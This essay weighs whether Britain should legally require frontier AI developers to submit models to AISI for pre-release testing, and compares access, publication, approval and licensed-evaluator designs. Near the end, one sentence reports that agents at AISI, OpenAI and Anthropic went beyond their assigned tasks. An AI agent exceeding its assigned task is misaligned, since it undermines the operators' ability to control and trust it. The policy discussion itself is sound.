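Another argument for the present system is that developers share more with a partner than with an inspector. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief's record. AISI has tested models with their filters off and read reasoning that customers never see. A statute could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to write one that made the company's engineers respond promptly and volunteer their concerns.

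This is the best argument against compulsion, but it is weaker than ministers suggest. A law can set a minimum and leave further cooperation voluntary. Banks must answer their supervisors' questions, and many also talk to them informally, partly because cooperating is likely to make supervision easier for them. The trust has also been less reliable than the minister's remark implies. In 2024, well before the White House took an interest, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

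Ministers can also argue that a law would soon be out of date. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs in September that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, the length would grow about fivefold in the year a bill might take to pass. The details of testing change quickly too. A law that fixed AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens would now require tests that miss many of the newest models' abilities. Parliament could avoid this by putting the duty to provide a model in the statute and leaving the methods to guidance, which officials can revise in weeks.

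Another defence of the status quo is that existing regulators already cover AI, a view that City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* attributes to DSIT. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sees merit in relying on regulators who know their own industries, but notes that many lack the money, powers and technical staff to deal with AI. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, but has no reason to check whether the same model can attack a power station.

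Supporters of a law also argue that the voluntary system is unfair to companies that cooperate. OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra, and AISI then published two sets of unflattering results. A rival that had refused would have saved its engineers' time and avoided the headlines. If customers punish companies for what testers find, the safest commercial choice is to refuse testing. A legal duty would remove the advantage of refusing, at least among companies that want to sell in Britain.

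That may be one reason why parts of the industry are asking for rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for government testing of the most advanced models before release and says "it is time to make that testing mandatory". Microsoft would require this only at "the true frontier", so for now most of the burden would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells other companies' models, so a delay would cost it money too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports common rules on transparency and stronger public bodies to test models before deployment, which would fit either a legal duty or a well-funded voluntary scheme.

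Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for pre-release testing to become the norm in the same week as Reynolds's interview. A norm is weaker than a law, but it is notable that the head of a service that depends on secrecy wants outsiders to examine these models.

The public seems to favour regulation. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator. Lord Holmes has an interest in the number, because he has been promoting his own bill for an AI Authority since 2023. The figure also does not show how many people would still want a regulator if it meant that new models reached Britain a month late.

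### Naming companies that refuse

MPs proposed a less demanding remedy in 2024. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, Greg Clark, then chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the next government "to publicly name any AI developers" that did not submit their models for pre-deployment testing. Clark believed that developers had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park.

Naming companies needs no new law, and it works on foreign companies too, since a developer in California cares what its customers read. It would also have answered an MP's question in January 2026 about which companies had given AISI their newest models. No government has made this a regular practice, probably because AISI depends on the companies it would have to name.

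A public list of developers that withhold models from AISI could also be unfair. In September 2026 it would have named Anthropic for withholding Mythos 5.1, although the American government may have been the reason. A fair entry would say when AISI asked for access, when and what kind of access the company offered, and how the company explained its decision. With those details published, a developer that had offered two days with an ordinary customer account could not claim to have cooperated. But a company with few British customers and no reputation for safety might not mind being listed.

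### Four ways to write the law

A law could require developers to give testers access to their models, publish information about them, wait for approval, or hire a licensed evaluator. A hypothetical case helps to compare these options. An American company plans to launch a closed model in Britain in June. Eight days before the launch, testers find that the model can take over a records system used by many hospitals.

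Under a **duty to notify and give access**, the developer would have to tell the government about the model and give it access for, say, 20 working days before launch. In the June case, testers would find the weakness in time to warn hospitals. The developer could fix its filters, but it could also launch on schedule without fixing them.

Compulsory testing would require a manageable number of staff. If the law covered 25 models a year and each needed six testers for 20 days, testing would take 3,000 working days, or roughly a year's work for 14 of AISI's hundred or so technical specialists. Computing would cost little by comparison. AISI estimated that a long hacking run with Claude Opus 4.5 costs $85, so a thousand runs would cost $85,000.

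Delay could cost the company far more. A developer that expects to earn an extra $10 million a day from a new model would lose $280 million by waiting four weeks. It would lose nothing if the model was going to be ready four weeks before release anyway and the government tested it alongside the company's own staff. The law would also have to specify what kind of access testers get, because a developer could otherwise meet its deadline by giving them a version that refuses every question they need to ask.

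**A duty to publish** is California's approach and the cheapest of the four options, particularly if Britain accepted documents that companies already write for California or the EU. It would cause almost no delay, and developers would be unlikely to abandon the British market over a document they had already published elsewhere. Because companies already publish such documents elsewhere, the duty would add little unless Parliament required more than California and the EU do, such as the length of each outside test and the testers' own summary of their findings. In the June case, hospitals might read about the weakness on launch day, when attackers could too. Publication is much more useful for judging a company over several years than for preparing for a particular model.

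A developer could be required to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, just as a drug company must prove its case to a regulator before selling a medicine. The hospital weakness would then stop the June launch until the developer had fixed it. In principle, this option gives the strongest protection, but it is also the slowest and most expensive, since every major update could need a new decision, and Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn.

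The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, and AISI itself considers the science too immature to do so. A regulator that required proof would have to reject nearly every model. If it accepted weaker evidence, it would be officially approving models based on a guess.

An approval requirement also gives less protection if only one country has it. If Britain refused to approve a model that was on sale elsewhere, criminals abroad could still use it against British hospitals, while the hospitals could not use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Approval makes much more sense if several countries with large markets require it together.

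A power to stop a release avoids some of these problems, because the company can launch unless the regulator finds a specific reason to object. British trading standards officers can already suspend sales of a product they suspect is dangerous while they have it tested. A similar power for AI might allow a 30-day suspension after a serious finding, with a quick appeal to a judge. In the June case, the regulator would have to show that the hospital weakness was real, which is far easier than proving that the rest of the model is safe. The border problem would remain, but if the developer held the model back in other countries too, hospitals would have a month to install a fix.

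Under a system of **licensed private evaluators**, the government would set standards and license testing companies, and each developer would have to use one. California's SB 813 is a step toward this, and the EU code already calls for independent evaluators. Developers would pay for the testing, and they would wait less than at a single government institute because several evaluators could work at once. An evaluator could also work at the developer's offices in San Francisco and send the same results to several governments.

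Conflicts of interest are the obvious danger. European makers of medical devices choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. One such body had certified the French company PIP, which was later found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. An evaluator in the June case would know that a client facing a delayed launch might hire someone else next time. The regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to. The government would still have to run some tests itself, because few private companies should hold classified information about biological weapons.

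*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the United States does with large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would first agree on levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires. That would fill the first gap the Commons committee listed, the lack of any definition of acceptable risk. It would also make the examiners' job easier, because without agreed levels two examiners could find the same ability in two models and demand different precautions.

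| Design | Cost | Delay | Hold over a company abroad | Effect on AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and give access | Moderate | None to about four weeks | Fines or lost British sales; weak for open weights | More secure access, perhaps less informal help |
| Publish | Low | Almost none | Same powers, and little reason for the company to leave | Small |
| Approval | High | Weeks or months, possibly for each major update | Same powers, but the strongest reason to avoid Britain | Its findings could block a product |
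| Licensed evaluators | Moderate to high, paid by developers | Depends on how many evaluators qualify | Evaluators can work abroad under contract | More work on standards and on checking evaluators |

### Should AISI become the regulator?

Someone would have to enforce any of these laws. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards. The best argument for this is that few people can evaluate a frontier model, and a new body would compete for them with both AISI and the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. A second institution might struggle to do the same, and a regulator without such people would have to rely heavily on what the companies told it.

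The case for a separate regulator is stronger, though. Many of AISI's scientists presumably came to do research, and might leave if they had to spend their days preparing evidence for court. Companies would have lawyers check every message to an institute that could fine them. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and wants to protect the voluntary cooperation its work has relied on. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, went further in September. It wants a new oversight body with enforcement powers to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The committee's own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates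 the work.

Another reason is that if AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself. Narayan's September statement listed AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose agents had gone beyond their tasks over the summer.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Creating a separate regulator would not entirely remove this difficulty. Companies would treat the two as one body if AISI had to pass on everything it learned, but the regulator would have to repeat AISI's tests if it passed on nothing. British aviation has a workable compromise. Air accident investigators are independent of the Civil Aviation Authority, which licenses airlines, and they look for causes without assigning blame, but they warn the authority when they find something dangerous. AISI could likewise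 agree with developers in advance on the few kinds of finding it must report, such as a working attack on hospital systems that the developer has declined to fix, and keep the rest of its conversations with their engineers confidential.
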